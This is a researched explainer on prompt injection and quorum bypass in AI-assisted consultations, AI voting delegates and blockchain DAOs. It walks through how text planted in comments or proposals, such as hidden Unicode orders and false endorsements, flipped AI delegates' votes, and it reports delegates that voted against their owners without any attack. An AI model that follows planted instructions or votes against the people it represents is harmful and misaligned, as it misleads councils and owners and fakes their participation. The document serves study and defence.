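# Prompt injection and quorum bypass in AI-assisted governance

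## How AI enters collective decisions and where outsiders can interfere

An AI-assisted governance system is a procedure for collective decisions in which an AI model summarises, scores, checks, recommends or votes at some step. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and continue it. Some of the systems are experiments in digital democracy. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British study in which participants preferred a model's group statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. It also mentions Israeli-Palestinian peace dialogues in which models cut deliberation from months to hours. Other systems run on blockchains, where a vote can move money without going through an official.

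All of these systems take in words or votes from people the organisers do not control. Here, an outsider is someone with black-box access, who can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its code or its hidden instructions. The taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), puts this at the low-knowledge end of a scale that runs up to full knowledge of the system. Attacks found on one model sometimes work on another, as NIST notes, so an outsider can practise on a freely downloadable model first. How much an outsider can learn from the target itself depends partly on how often it returns results. A consultation may publish only one report at the end, while another service may return a score on every attempt.

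### One decision in four steps

Suppose a town asks its residents whether to close a shopping street to cars. Residents write comments and cast votes, and a model summarises the comments for the council. A rule sets how many people must take part and how many of them must vote yes. If both requirements are met, the town closes the street to cars.

Submission is the step open to outsiders by right. Anyone may write a comment and perhaps attach a document. If the town does not check who is writing, one person can also run Sybil identities (many accounts presented as separate people) or send comments faster than anyone can check them.

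In the second step, the model processes the text. The outsider cannot directly change the model, its settings or the organiser's instructions, but the outsider's comment goes into the same input as those instructions. The comment may therefore cause the model to write a summary that leaves out an opinion or reports an agreement that does not exist.

How an outsider can interfere with the count depends on whether ordinary code or a model does the counting. Ordinary code accepts only ballots, so the outsider has to supply more ballots or ballots that carry more weight. If a model reads the submissions and announces the result, anything that can go wrong when a model summarizes submissions can also go wrong in the count.

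Execution is usually the hardest step for outsiders to reach, but they can reach it in two ways. They may have written what the system executes, as when a proposal comes with its own code. Or the model's output may trigger the action directly. NIST's list of generative AI risks includes software that turns a model's output into a command and runs it without human supervision.

### Why a model can take a comment for an order

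The town's software sends the model one string of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data and || joins two strings end to end. In the town's case, p asks for a fair summary and d is the comments. Joining the strings does not prevent d from containing its own instructions. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow it as an instruction instead of processing it as data.

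Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Engineers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never execute the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs offer no place to make that separation. The model predicts the next word or word fragment from all the text so far, which includes both instructions and data. He concludes that engineers may never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection.

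Developers label each part of a chat model's input as the developer's instructions, the user's messages or material fetched by a tool, and they train the model to give some labels priority over others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary. There is now some evidence on why the labels fail.

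In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role labels affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers ran it on text written in the style of one label but carrying another, its results followed the style. In one test conversation, passages written like the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, although they were labelled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

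Newer commercial models also lose track of who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models carried out a malicious request when the user made it and when it came in outside material that posed as the user. The rates were 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4, and 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, so both models obeyed the outside text about as often as the user. Claude Opus 4.8 did better at telling them apart, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The set-up favoured the attacker because the researchers did not filter the outside text, and the tasks were office errands rather than summaries of public comments. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular consultation, but the underlying failure is relevant to all of them.

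David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". Edelman and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that the chat format already contains reliable markers of who said what, which a very small network could use, and that models learn looser cues because those work about as well on ordinary conversations. If they are right, better training might fix much of the problem. But if the town's software pastes forty comments into the same message as the request to summarise them, everything in that message carries one label, and even a model that tracked labels perfectly could not use them to separate the comments from the request.

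NIST distinguishes direct from indirect injection by the attacker's position. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types to the model. In indirect injection, a third party plants text in a document, web page or other source that the model later reads, often harming the main user. David C's example is a CV with a hidden line addressed to the recruiter's model. A resident could attempt direct injection by chatting with the town's AI assistant, or indirect injection by attaching a report with an instruction buried in it. An ordinary comment fits neither description neatly, because the resident types it straight into the system but the model's main user is the official who asked for the summary. That official may never see the comment that distorted the summary.

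### Why the text box has to stay open

A public consultation cannot keep outside text away from its model, as a company worried about prompt injection can, because its purpose is to collect that text. Gudiño and colleagues distinguish attacks that need privileged access, such as tampering with training data, from attacks by participants. Ordinary infrastructure security can stop the first kind but not the second, because digital democracy requires citizens to submit text.

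The town could replace the comment box with tick-boxes. That would remove the injection problem, but it would also defeat most of the purpose of the consultation, because officials would learn only the answers to questions they had already thought of. The town could instead screen comments for suspicious phrases, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad wording, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. A screen would also block some legitimate comments by mistake, and officials would not hear from the citizens who wrote them.

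Outsiders have a stronger incentive to interfere when money is at stake. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain Ethereum, predicted in September 2025 that if an AI allocated funding, people would plant jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's restrictions) along with demands for the money wherever they could (ForkLog, *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, 2025).

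### Quorum and decision threshold

A quorum is the minimum participation or voting weight required for a valid decision. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, defines it by attendance, as the number of members who must be present for a meeting's business to be valid. NACo's *Robert's Rules 102* (2025), a training presentation for county officials, reproduces this definition. According to Purdue Extension's guide to the rules, a quorum is meant to prevent an unrepresentative group from acting in the name of the whole organisation.

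The decision threshold, a separate test from the quorum, is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass, such as a simple majority or two thirds. Under the version of the rules that Clemson University hosts, a majority means a majority of the votes cast, ignoring blanks, once a quorum is present. In a club of 100 members with a quorum of 51, if 60 attend and only 30 vote, 16 yes votes meet both tests and carry the motion, although only 16% of the members voted for it.

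A single vote can decide whether a motion reaches a two-thirds majority, which requires at least twice as many votes in favour as against. In NACo's worked examples, 40 to 20 passes and 33 to 17 fails, one vote short.

Some procedures have no quorum. Reed's Rules, on the Washington State Legislature's website, notes that in some assemblies whoever attends may act for everyone else. A consultation open to anyone who wants to write in is similar. Someone must then judge whether enough residents took part, and may rely on the model's summary to do so.

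### Counting by code and counting by model

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), the purest case of counting by code, votes trigger code on a blockchain and are usually weighted by tokens held. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts their combined treasuries at more than $30 billion. Token weighting is a defence against Sybil identities. Blockchain addresses are pseudonymous, so one vote per address would reward whoever made the most addresses, whereas splitting a hundred tokens across a hundred addresses gains no extra votes. But token weighting also lets anyone gain votes by buying or borrowing tokens.

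*Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. A member submits a proposal containing a plain-language description and the code that will run if the proposal passes. Members vote, and a governance contract (a program stored on the blockchain) records the votes. In the system that Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor* documents, the contract checks the quorum, then the majority, and holds a passed proposal in a queue, typically for two days, before the code runs. Tally gives the quorum of Compound, a lending service, as 4% of all tokens, counted in yes votes, so holders of 4% of the tokens could pass a proposal if few votes were cast against it.

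OpenZeppelin publishes ready-made smart contracts for voting, in which a ballot can be against, for or abstain. Nothing a voter writes can affect how the contract counts the votes.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes a "representative agent", a model instructed to read the answers of several other models and "determine a single, coherent conclusion". It is not instructed to tally the answers. A design like this can fail without an attacker, since Gudiño and colleagues found that off-the-shelf LLMs do poorly at the arithmetic and aggregation that a majority rule requires. It can also fail because one of the answers contains text that the model follows as an instruction.

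In a mixed design, the model labels each comment "for", "against" or "unclear", and code counts the labels. This makes the arithmetic safe, but the labels remain as open to manipulation as before, and the code includes any false labels in the totals.

Models can also enter on the voters' side. Many DAOs let token holders hand their voting power to a delegate who follows proposals for them. An AI delegate is a model instructed with a person's or institution's preferences that recommends or casts votes for them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested a forerunner of such delegates by training models on volunteers' choices between policies from the two main programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, then having them predict each volunteer's choices on other policies. The models' predictions were more accurate than assuming that everyone backs their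 own side's programme. This gives some support to AI delegation, but the thesis also warns that strategic inputs could alter a delegate's behaviour and with it the collective result.

### Three senses of quorum bypass

"Quorum bypass" appears to have no settled technical definition. Feichtinger and colleagues sort attacks on DAOs into bribery, control of tokens, exploitation of human-computer interaction, and flaws in code or protocol, but they don't call any of these categories quorum bypass. Broadly, the term means getting a decision carried out without the real participation that its quorum is meant to guarantee. This can happen in three distinct ways.

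An attacker can meet a quorum by using Sybil accounts to inflate a headcount or borrowed tokens to inflate a token vote. The count is then accurate but doesn't reflect the participation that the quorum assumes. OpenZeppelin's contracts read each voter's weight from a snapshot taken when voting opens, which stops loans that begin and end within a single transaction. Tokens that the attacker has already borrowed at the snapshot still count. Tokens bought outright are harder to classify. The rules treat the buyer as a full participant, but a stranger who buys in for one vote and then sells is close to the unrepresentative group described in Purdue's guide.

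An attacker can also make a model report support that nobody gave. The residents' comments are unchanged, but the council reads in the model's summary that residents broadly agree. NIST cites demonstrations in which injected text made systems produce arbitrarily incorrect summaries or hide particular sources. This attack depends on someone relying on the model's account of the result, so it fails where code counts genuine ballots and the council uses that count.

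The remaining route is to get the action carried out without interfering with the vote count. Ma and colleagues found a DAO in which an account chosen by the developer, rather than the vote, controlled how long voting lasted and how much voting power a proposal needed. They also found more than 600 DAOs in which unidentified parties controlled privileged functions. These are mostly openings for insiders. An outsider gets a comparable opening when a model can use tools to act. If the town let its model order the barriers, an attacker could use an injected comment to try to trigger the order, regardless of the vote. David C advises assuming that the worst case is the same as giving the attacker those tools directly.

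Persuading real voters, even with a lie, is different from faking participation. Ma and colleagues describe a July 2022 attack on YAM, a DAO, in which the attacker submitted a proposal with a description copied from an earlier one about returning rewards. The proposal contained code to transfer ownership of the governance contract to the attacker. A member who voted yes because of that description was deceived, but the vote was real and the contract counted it correctly. AI delegates make this distinction harder to draw. A delegate that weighs a misleading argument and votes yes has made the same mistake as that member. If it votes yes because the proposal contained a command, its owner's participation is false, and the case belongs in the same category as borrowed tokens and Sybil accounts.

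## AI delegates that read the proposals they vote on

An AI delegate has to read a proposal before voting on it, so anyone entitled to submit a proposal can put text in front of every delegate that will vote on it. The author usually wants the proposal to pass.

AI delegates are appealing because most people own small stakes in many things and read almost none of the paperwork. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Demir, Hines-Pierce et al., 2025) proposes them for people who invest through mutual funds. Fund managers now cast the votes with little knowledge of what each investor wants.

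### Two delegates and two changed votes

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, built two AI delegates and then attacked them. He described the results in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, published in 2026 by his research lab, Free Systems, after the January news that JPMorgan would use AI in shareholder voting. The lab releases new research every week, as Hall explains in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), so the post is a quick demonstration, not a full study.

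For the first delegate, Hall worked with Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to write down his views on how companies should be run. He then gave the delegate a real shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended a no vote, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. Next, he hid a message in the proposal using Unicode characters that are invisible on a screen but that the model reads normally. The message ordered a yes vote and falsely claimed that large investors and the two main proxy advisers supported the proposal. The delegate changed its recommendation to yes.

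Proxy advisers tell investors how to vote at company meetings, and the largest is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Hall built his second delegate, on Claude Sonnet 4, to imitate ISS. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles and compared the model's recommendations with ISS's on 35 real proposals. With the best instructions, the model and ISS agreed on over 90% of them. Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing long-term shareholder value over accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed how often they agreed.

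Hall attacked this delegate with visible text, because a real proposer who hid a message would risk getting caught. Various reframings swayed a model without the ISS instructions, but most of them failed on the ISS imitator. The exception involved a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity efforts. ISS had opposed it, and so did the imitator at first. Hall then added a section that looked like guidance for evaluating the proposal and said that major asset managers supported the idea, and the imitator changed its recommendation to yes.

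### How far the demonstration goes

Hall's two successes show that planted text can change a delegate's vote, even when the delegate has detailed instructions about its owner's views. Hall doesn't report how many attacks he tried or how often each one worked, so his results don't give an attack success rate. He says that recent models often notice hidden text and object to it.

Some of the change could also be chance. Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, put identical questions about contested board elections to four chatbots at different times and from different places. In 38% of the contests, a single model's vote changed at least once without any attack. The chatbots drew on different sources from one run to the next, so a delegate that reads one fixed document probably varies less. Still, a proper test would run the clean and altered proposals many times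 each and compare how often the delegate votes yes.

It is also unclear which part of the Microsoft message swayed Hall's delegate. Hall thinks the delegate believed the false endorsements, but the message also directly ordered it to vote yes, and he didn't test the two separately. The difference matters because a defence that blocked planted orders would not stop a delegate from believing false claims.

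Hall wrote the delegates' instructions himself and could see the result of each attack immediately. Most outsiders lack these advantages and might have to rehearse on a different model. The hidden message is fairly easy to block, since ordinary code can delete invisible characters before the text reaches the model. The Disney text is harder to filter because it is plain English, although Hall admits that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

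Hall reached the figure of over 90% by adjusting the instructions until the match was good, and mentions no test on a separate set of proposals. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, ran a much larger comparison with Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta. Given the text of a proposal, the arguments on both sides and the relevant ISS guideline, the model matched ISS on 75% of 4,566 proposals. ISS recommended a yes vote on about 74% of the full sample of 5,185, so a program that always answered yes would have done about as well. Without the guidelines, the model matched ISS on 72% of the full sample, and Lee and Souther's counts imply that it agreed with only about a fifth of ISS's no recommendations.

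Rewording the instructions made little difference to these averages. Instructing the model to follow the guideline strictly raised the match to 76%, and telling it to act as a fund manager lowered it to 72%. But an average can stay steady while individual votes change in both directions, and Lee and Souther did not test attacks.

No published replication of Hall's attack appears to exist. His own follow-up, described in Poets&Quants for Execs' *Training AI To Govern For Us*, instead tested whether delegates can learn what their owners want. About thirty Stanford students voted on ten shareholder proposals and later trained personal delegates by talking to them. The delegates, which ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, matched their owners' votes 62% of the time on average, against the 50% expected from guessing. Two matched all ten votes.

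The class then put the delegates in a simulated legislature, where they could make speeches and trade votes for tokens. One delegate voted against all of its owner's preferences. Another changed its vote on the proposal its owner cared about most, with no clear justification. Nobody had planted text to manipulate them. If delegates can fail this way without an attack, an owner who sees a surprising vote will have trouble telling whether an attack caused it.

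### Agreement with past votes

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of an AI delegate in DAOs. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose an option on each of 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. Software tools supplied the agent with each proposal, discussion from the DAO's forum, the progress of the vote and market data. Its choice matched the actual outcome in 92.5% of cases, while the average human voter sided with the outcome 76.6% of the time.

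The winning option in these votes took 94% of the voting power on average, and 99% or more in half of them. On two-option proposals, the agent matched 99% of outcomes when the proposal called for a change to the DAO's system and 64% when it did not. A delegate that approved nearly every change would probably have scored well without understanding much.

Capponi and colleagues separately analyzed 156 contested proposals, in which the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power. Agreement fell to 54.2% on these proposals. It was 58.1% on the 118 with two options, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Across all 156, the agent's choice matched that of 67% of individual voters on average but only 45% of the voting power, so it tended to side with the many small holders against the few large ones.

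The agent could also see the running vote, which partly reveals the outcome. This made little difference to the average match rate, since a version given only the information available when voting opened still matched 91.7% of outcomes. The two versions chose differently on 134 proposals, about 4% of the total.

None of this measures resistance to manipulation. A delegate that obeys every order hidden in a proposal would score the same as one that ignores such orders if the past proposals used to test them contained none. People wrote these proposals to persuade other people, and few if any had a reason to write for a model. An attacker would also choose which vote to attack, probably a close one with money at stake, while the 92.5% comes mostly from votes that were never in doubt.

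*The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) finds that AI recommendations serve company value better than those of ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis. But a delegate that chooses well on honest text could still follow instructions planted in a proposal, so judging delegates by results also leaves their resistance to attack untested. Capponi and colleagues leave tests with adversarial prompts to future work. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, found no study that measured agreement between AI and human votes under attack.

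Reading more sources makes a delegate better informed but also gives outsiders more ways to influence it. The DAO-AI agent is instructed to weigh the positive and negative comments on the forum, so someone who can post there can put text in front of the agent without writing a proposal. Web sources can also influence a model when there is no attacker. Hall told Gilson about a study of voting advice in Japan in which every model recommended the Communist Party to users with left-of-centre views. The major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI models from their sites, while the party's newspaper had left its archive open.

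### Where delegates are in use

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ is the best-known case, though little about it is public. *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times in January 2026, said the bank's asset-management unit had cut ties with proxy advisers and would use Proxy IQ to manage votes and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. A month later, *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Winston & Strawn, was still citing media reports.

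Hall writes of AI voting for $7 trillion in assets, but the Bloomberg report says only that the AI will assist with voting, so a person may still make each decision. The model behind Proxy IQ, its instructions and any tests against planted text do not appear to be public, so nobody outside the bank can say whether Hall's attacks would work on it.

*Staying Alive*, a review of company votes in the first half of 2026 by Carter, Carlock and colleagues, notes that Wells Fargo has also adopted an AI voting tool. The review found that ISS's influence had not faded. Executive pay plans that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, compared with 26 points the year before.

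AI delegates in DAOs are still closer to research than to deployment. Capponi and colleagues mention proposals for personal AI voting agents in the Arbitrum DAO, and Hall says that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates. Xia and colleagues reviewed five AI governance systems, including DAO-AI, and found that none had run in a live DAO with real stakes.

If AI delegates come into use, they could supply much of the turnout. Xia and colleagues cite a study that put average participation in DAO votes at 6.3%. Estin and colleagues point out that some shareholder contests also need individual investors' votes to reach a quorum. They expect many smaller institutions to rely on the same few widely available chatbots, and even large investors' own systems to run on the major models.

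### Twenty votes on one model

Suppose an organisation needs 50 votes for a quorum and a simple majority to pass a proposal. Forty members vote in person, 22 for and 18 against. Another 20 members use AI delegates that all run on one model, and all of them vote against. The delegates bring turnout to 60, so the vote is valid, and the proposal fails by 22 to 38. If the proposer had added text to the proposal that made half of the delegates vote for it instead, it would have passed by 32 to 28.

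| Votes counted | Turnout | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 40 | 22 | 18 | No quorum |
| People and delegates, clean text | 60 | 22 | 38 | Fails |
| People and delegates, ten flipped | 60 | 32 | 28 | Passes |

Each vote flipped from no to aye closes the gap by two. The gap was 16, so nine flips would have passed the proposal by 31 to 29. A two-thirds threshold would have required 40 votes in favour, or 18 flips.

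The proposer can try to sway all 20 delegates with a single passage, rather than having to find and persuade nine people individually. If the proposer knows which model the delegates use, they can test the passage on it a few times to get a rough idea of how many are likely to switch their votes. Some may not switch because their owners gave them different instructions.

Turnout is 60 with or without the attack, so checking the quorum cannot detect it. But the owners of the ten flipped delegates wanted to vote no. Without those ten votes, turnout would be 50, just enough for a quorum, and the proposal would fail by 22 to 28. With one more flip, only 49 of the 60 votes would reflect what their owners wanted, and the organisation would be acting without the real participation its quorum requires.

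### Possible remedies

Hall recommends instructing delegates to look at what a proposal requires and to discount claims about who supports it. Both of his successful attacks used such claims, so the advice fits his evidence, although he did not test it. But endorsements can be useful information. Estin and colleagues found that chatbots cited the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis more often than any other reason for their votes, so a false endorsement exploits a kind of evidence the models already rely on.

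Checking a claimed endorsement would be better than ignoring it, but a small investor's delegate may have no way to check because, as Lee and Souther note, ISS keeps most of its recommendations behind a paywall. The instruction to discount endorsements is also only text in the model's input, so a planted order can compete with it. It would not stop an attack that used some other argument.

Hall also wants software to warn users when small changes in wording change the recommendation. A delegate could read several versions of a proposal, perhaps with a different section removed each time, and report whether its answer stayed the same. This check would probably have caught the Disney attack, because removing the added section restores the original text. It would miss an attack that worked on every version. Close votes would also produce false alarms, because the chatbots in Estin and colleagues'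 test often changed their answers to identical questions.

The organisation would then have to decide what a delegate does after a warning. If it abstains, turnout falls. In the example, 11 abstentions would cut turnout to 49 and void the vote, so someone who expected to lose could plant text just to set off warnings.

Using different models limits how many votes one passage can change. If the 20 delegates were split evenly across four models, a passage that worked on only one model could flip at most five votes, and the proposal would still fail 27 to 33. If they were split evenly across two models, flipping all ten delegates on one would pass it. In this example, the organisation is safe from an attack on a single model only if no model runs more than eight delegates. The protection shrinks if the same passage works on several models.

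Hall supports diversity for a different reason. He wants AI companies to offer models with a range of political outlooks, so that users can choose one close to their own values. That could improve representation without improving security, since two delegates with opposite politics may run on the same underlying model and be vulnerable to the same injected text.

Human confirmation gives the owner a chance to stop a bad vote. Hall advises treating AI as one adviser among many and says he won't let his own delegate vote unsupervised again soon. The students in his class had no veto, and one watched her delegate vote against everything she wanted. Confirmation would have helped her because she knew her own views on the proposals. It helps less when the owner hasn't read the proposal, which is the usual reason for having a delegate. That owner sees only the delegate's recommendation and reasons,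 which may repeat the false endorsements. Even an owner who reads the proposal won't see any invisible text in it.

Requiring owners to confirm a delegate's vote before it counts would bring the quorum closer to its purpose, because every vote towards the 50 would involve a person who had at least responded. But many owners might not respond, and the organisation would be back to 40 votes and no decision.

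Xia and colleagues discuss bounded influence, a rule that would cap AI agents' share of the total voting power. In the example, the 20 delegates cast a third of the votes. If they were capped at 20% of the votes cast, each delegate would have half a vote, giving them a combined weight of 10 out of 50. That is just enough to meet the quorum. Under any lower cap, the delegates could not make up for the missing people.

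The cap can make an attack easier. With a 20% cap, the proposal fails by 22 to 28 on clean text, and seven flips are enough to pass it, compared with nine without a cap. This happens because in-person voters favoured the proposal and the cap weakens the delegates who were blocking it. If in-person voters had opposed it by 22 to 18, the same cap would raise the number of flips needed from 13 to 15.

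Xia and colleagues found no DAO that enforces such a cap. A DAO would have to tell AI voters from human ones and stop one person from posing as several, and no current standard guarantees that. A member who runs an AI delegate from an ordinary blockchain account looks the same as a member who votes by hand, so in practice the cap would apply only to members who admitted to using a delegate.

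## Blockchain votes in which attackers met the quorum

Attackers have met DAO quorums without help from AI. In the votes described here, ordinary code counted the tokens and applied the rules exactly. The attackers won because they held enough tokens at the time of the count.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk issued Bean, a digital currency designed to stay worth one US dollar. People who deposited assets with Beanstalk received voting power. A proposal could take effect by two routes. On the ordinary route, the code in an approved proposal ran after a seven-day wait, according to Cyfrin, a blockchain security company. The emergency route, meant for urgent repairs, required two thirds of all voting power in favour, but the code could run one day after submission.

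gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, an article for the bug-bounty company Immunefi, reproduces the contract's code and reconstructs the attack. It began on 16 April 2022 with two proposals. One would send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and the other would give $250,000 in Bean to Ukraine's official donation address. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, add that members could not inspect the harmful code during the one-day wait, because the attacker had not yet put it on the blockchain.

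The one-day wait started when the attacker submitted the proposals, and voting stayed open throughout. Members therefore had time to react to the proposals but not to the result.

The next day the attacker took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. That transaction can include other actions between borrowing and repaying. The lender needs no collateral, because if the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan. Two years before the Beanstalk attack, *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) described how someone could use a flash loan to take over another DAO, MakerDAO. The lending service Aave then charged 0.09% per flash loan, or $900,000 on a loan of $1 billion.

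The Beanstalk attacker borrowed about $1 billion from Aave and roughly $44 million from two other services. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave the attacker voting power immediately. The contract checked that the proposal was valid, a day had passed, voting was still open and two thirds of the voting power was in favour. All four conditions were met, so the contract ran the proposal's code, which moved the funds to the attacker. The attacker repaid the loans in the same transaction.

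The requirement of two thirds of all voting power was strict and served as both quorum and decision threshold, but an attacker could meet it by making deposits, which created new voting power. If the other members held an amount W, an attacker who added x had a share of x / (x + W), which reaches two thirds when x is twice W. The attacker could borrow that much, and the other members could not have stopped the proposal even if all of them had voted against it.

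Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at around $76 million. gmhacker.eth gives nearly the same figures, $181 million and $77 million, and explains that the profit was smaller than the damage because much of what the attacker took was Bean, which Beanstalk's team destroyed. In a summary quoted by The Paypers, a payments news site, the project's leaders blamed the attack on their failure to use a measure of support that resisted flash loans.

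### Synthetify, October 2023

Synthetify was a financial service on the Solana blockchain, and its DAO had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how an attacker bought enough of its tokens to make proposals and outvote the three largest holders. Over two months, the attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker could be fairly sure nobody was watching.

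The attacker then submitted a similar-looking proposal containing code to withdraw the DAO's funds. It passed unopposed after seven days of voting, and the DAO lost about $230,000. A news item carried by Binance (2023) says the attacker's own tokens met the quorum. It reports only ten proposals, nine of them empty, and may be describing just the last batch.

Ma and colleagues attribute the members' absence to a lack of documentation on how to take part. That can only be part of the explanation, since the DAO had been inactive for ten months. The security firm Neodyme also points to a mispriced token, which would have made control of the vote cheap relative to the DAO's remaining assets.

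Unlike Beanstalk's members, Synthetify's had a week in which they might have outvoted the attacker. A month later, members of Indexed Finance, another declining project, did outvote one. After someone tipped off one of its founders about a hostile proposal, the founder called for votes against it, and the proposal failed by a margin worth about $90 in tokens, according to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*. Feichtinger and colleagues report that within days a second attacker bought more tokens than the first, and the members could not raise enough votes to win again. The second attacker withdrew the proposal in return for about $10,000.

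In July 2026, an attacker spent roughly $4 million on tokens to pass a proposal at BonkDAO and took an estimated $20.5 million from its treasury, according to Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026). Hypernative sells software that detects such attacks, but BonkDAO's own statement, reported in The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*, gives a similar loss. The stolen funds were BonkDAO's own tokens, so the attacker may not have been able to sell them all for that much.

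A quorum deters an attacker from buying votes only if the tokens needed to meet it cost more than the attacker can take from the treasury. Feichtinger and colleagues compared these amounts for DAOs in which only delegated tokens can vote. In March 2024, the treasury of one such DAO, Ampleforth, was worth about five times as much as all its delegated tokens, even without counting the Ampleforth tokens it held. An attacker can also resell the tokens after the vote, which reduces the cost to trading fees and any fall in the tokens' price.

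### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Beanstalk | Synthetify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting weight fixed at an earlier date | Would have stopped it | No effect | Recent buyers cannot vote |
| Delay before voting opens | Not enough alone | No effect | Slower decisions |
| Time lock before the code runs | Very probably | Only if someone noticed | Urgent repairs have to wait |
| Veto | Only with a suspicious vetoer | Yes, with an attentive vetoer | A few people can overrule the vote |
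| Higher quorum | Only if set very high | Perhaps, by raising the price | Honest proposals fail |

A snapshot of voting weight from an earlier date, like the one OpenZeppelin's contracts use, would have excluded the Beanstalk attacker's flash-loaned deposit. Synthetify's attacker had bought tokens and used them for weeks, so a snapshot would have included those tokens. But, as Wango and colleagues note, people who buy tokens after the snapshot date have no say in decisions that affect them.

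Some DAOs also weight votes by how long members commit to holding their tokens. At Curve, a token exchange, members lock tokens for up to four years, and their voting weight depends on the amount locked and the time left on the lock. Wango and colleagues know of no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's votes. The rule would make it expensive to buy tokens for one vote and then resell them, but it also gives long-standing holders more power over newcomers.

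Attackers can defeat a snapshot by acquiring tokens well in advance. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a July 2024 attack on Compound to 29 accounts that had acquired tokens over the previous four months. Two hostile proposals failed. The third passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with more than 680,000 in favour, and 82% of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes. Pahari and colleagues think the attack would probably have failed if Compound had extended voting after a late surge, as three of the 48 DAOs they studied do, or had allowed only no votes at the end, as Lido does. Neither rule would have stopped the attack on Synthetify, because nobody there was waiting to vote no.

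A delay before voting opens gives members time to organise. Of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 11 wait between one and seven days, while eight let voting start immediately. A delay alone would not have saved Beanstalk, because the attacker could have taken out the loan once voting opened. A delay helps more when the contract fixes voting weights at the end of it, because members can delegate unused tokens before then, although the attacker can also use that time to buy more tokens.

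A time lock makes an approved proposal wait before its code runs. gmhacker.eth blames the Beanstalk loss on the lack of one. In the reconstruction, the proposal's code returned the attacker's deposit, which the attacker then used to repay the loan. With a time lock, the deposit would not have come back in time, and the failed repayment would have caused the blockchain to undo both the loan and the votes. An attacker who could withdraw the deposit some other way might have avoided this, if the votes still counted after the withdrawal. Members would then have had to cancel the proposal during the wait.

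Time locks also let people who dislike a decision withdraw their money before it takes effect. Nine of the DAOs in the sample that vote on a blockchain have no time lock, and the rest wait one to three days. A few more days would probably have made no difference at Synthetify, where a week had already passed without any member voting.

Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted person or committee could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Ten cases are too few to show how much a veto helps, and the attack on Yuan Finance succeeded because the party with veto power did not use it.

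A vetoer at Beanstalk would have had one day to cancel a proposal whose code nobody could read, and a firm policy of rejecting unreadable code would have been enough to stop it. A vetoer at Synthetify would have had a week, but an abandoned project may not have anyone willing to monitor proposals. At Venus, another DAO, a proposal to take control of the treasury won a majority of the votes, but the vetoer cancelled it. That saved the treasury, but the same power could block a proposal that members had good reason to support. Compound's members accepted this risk and appointed a vetoer after the 2024 attack.

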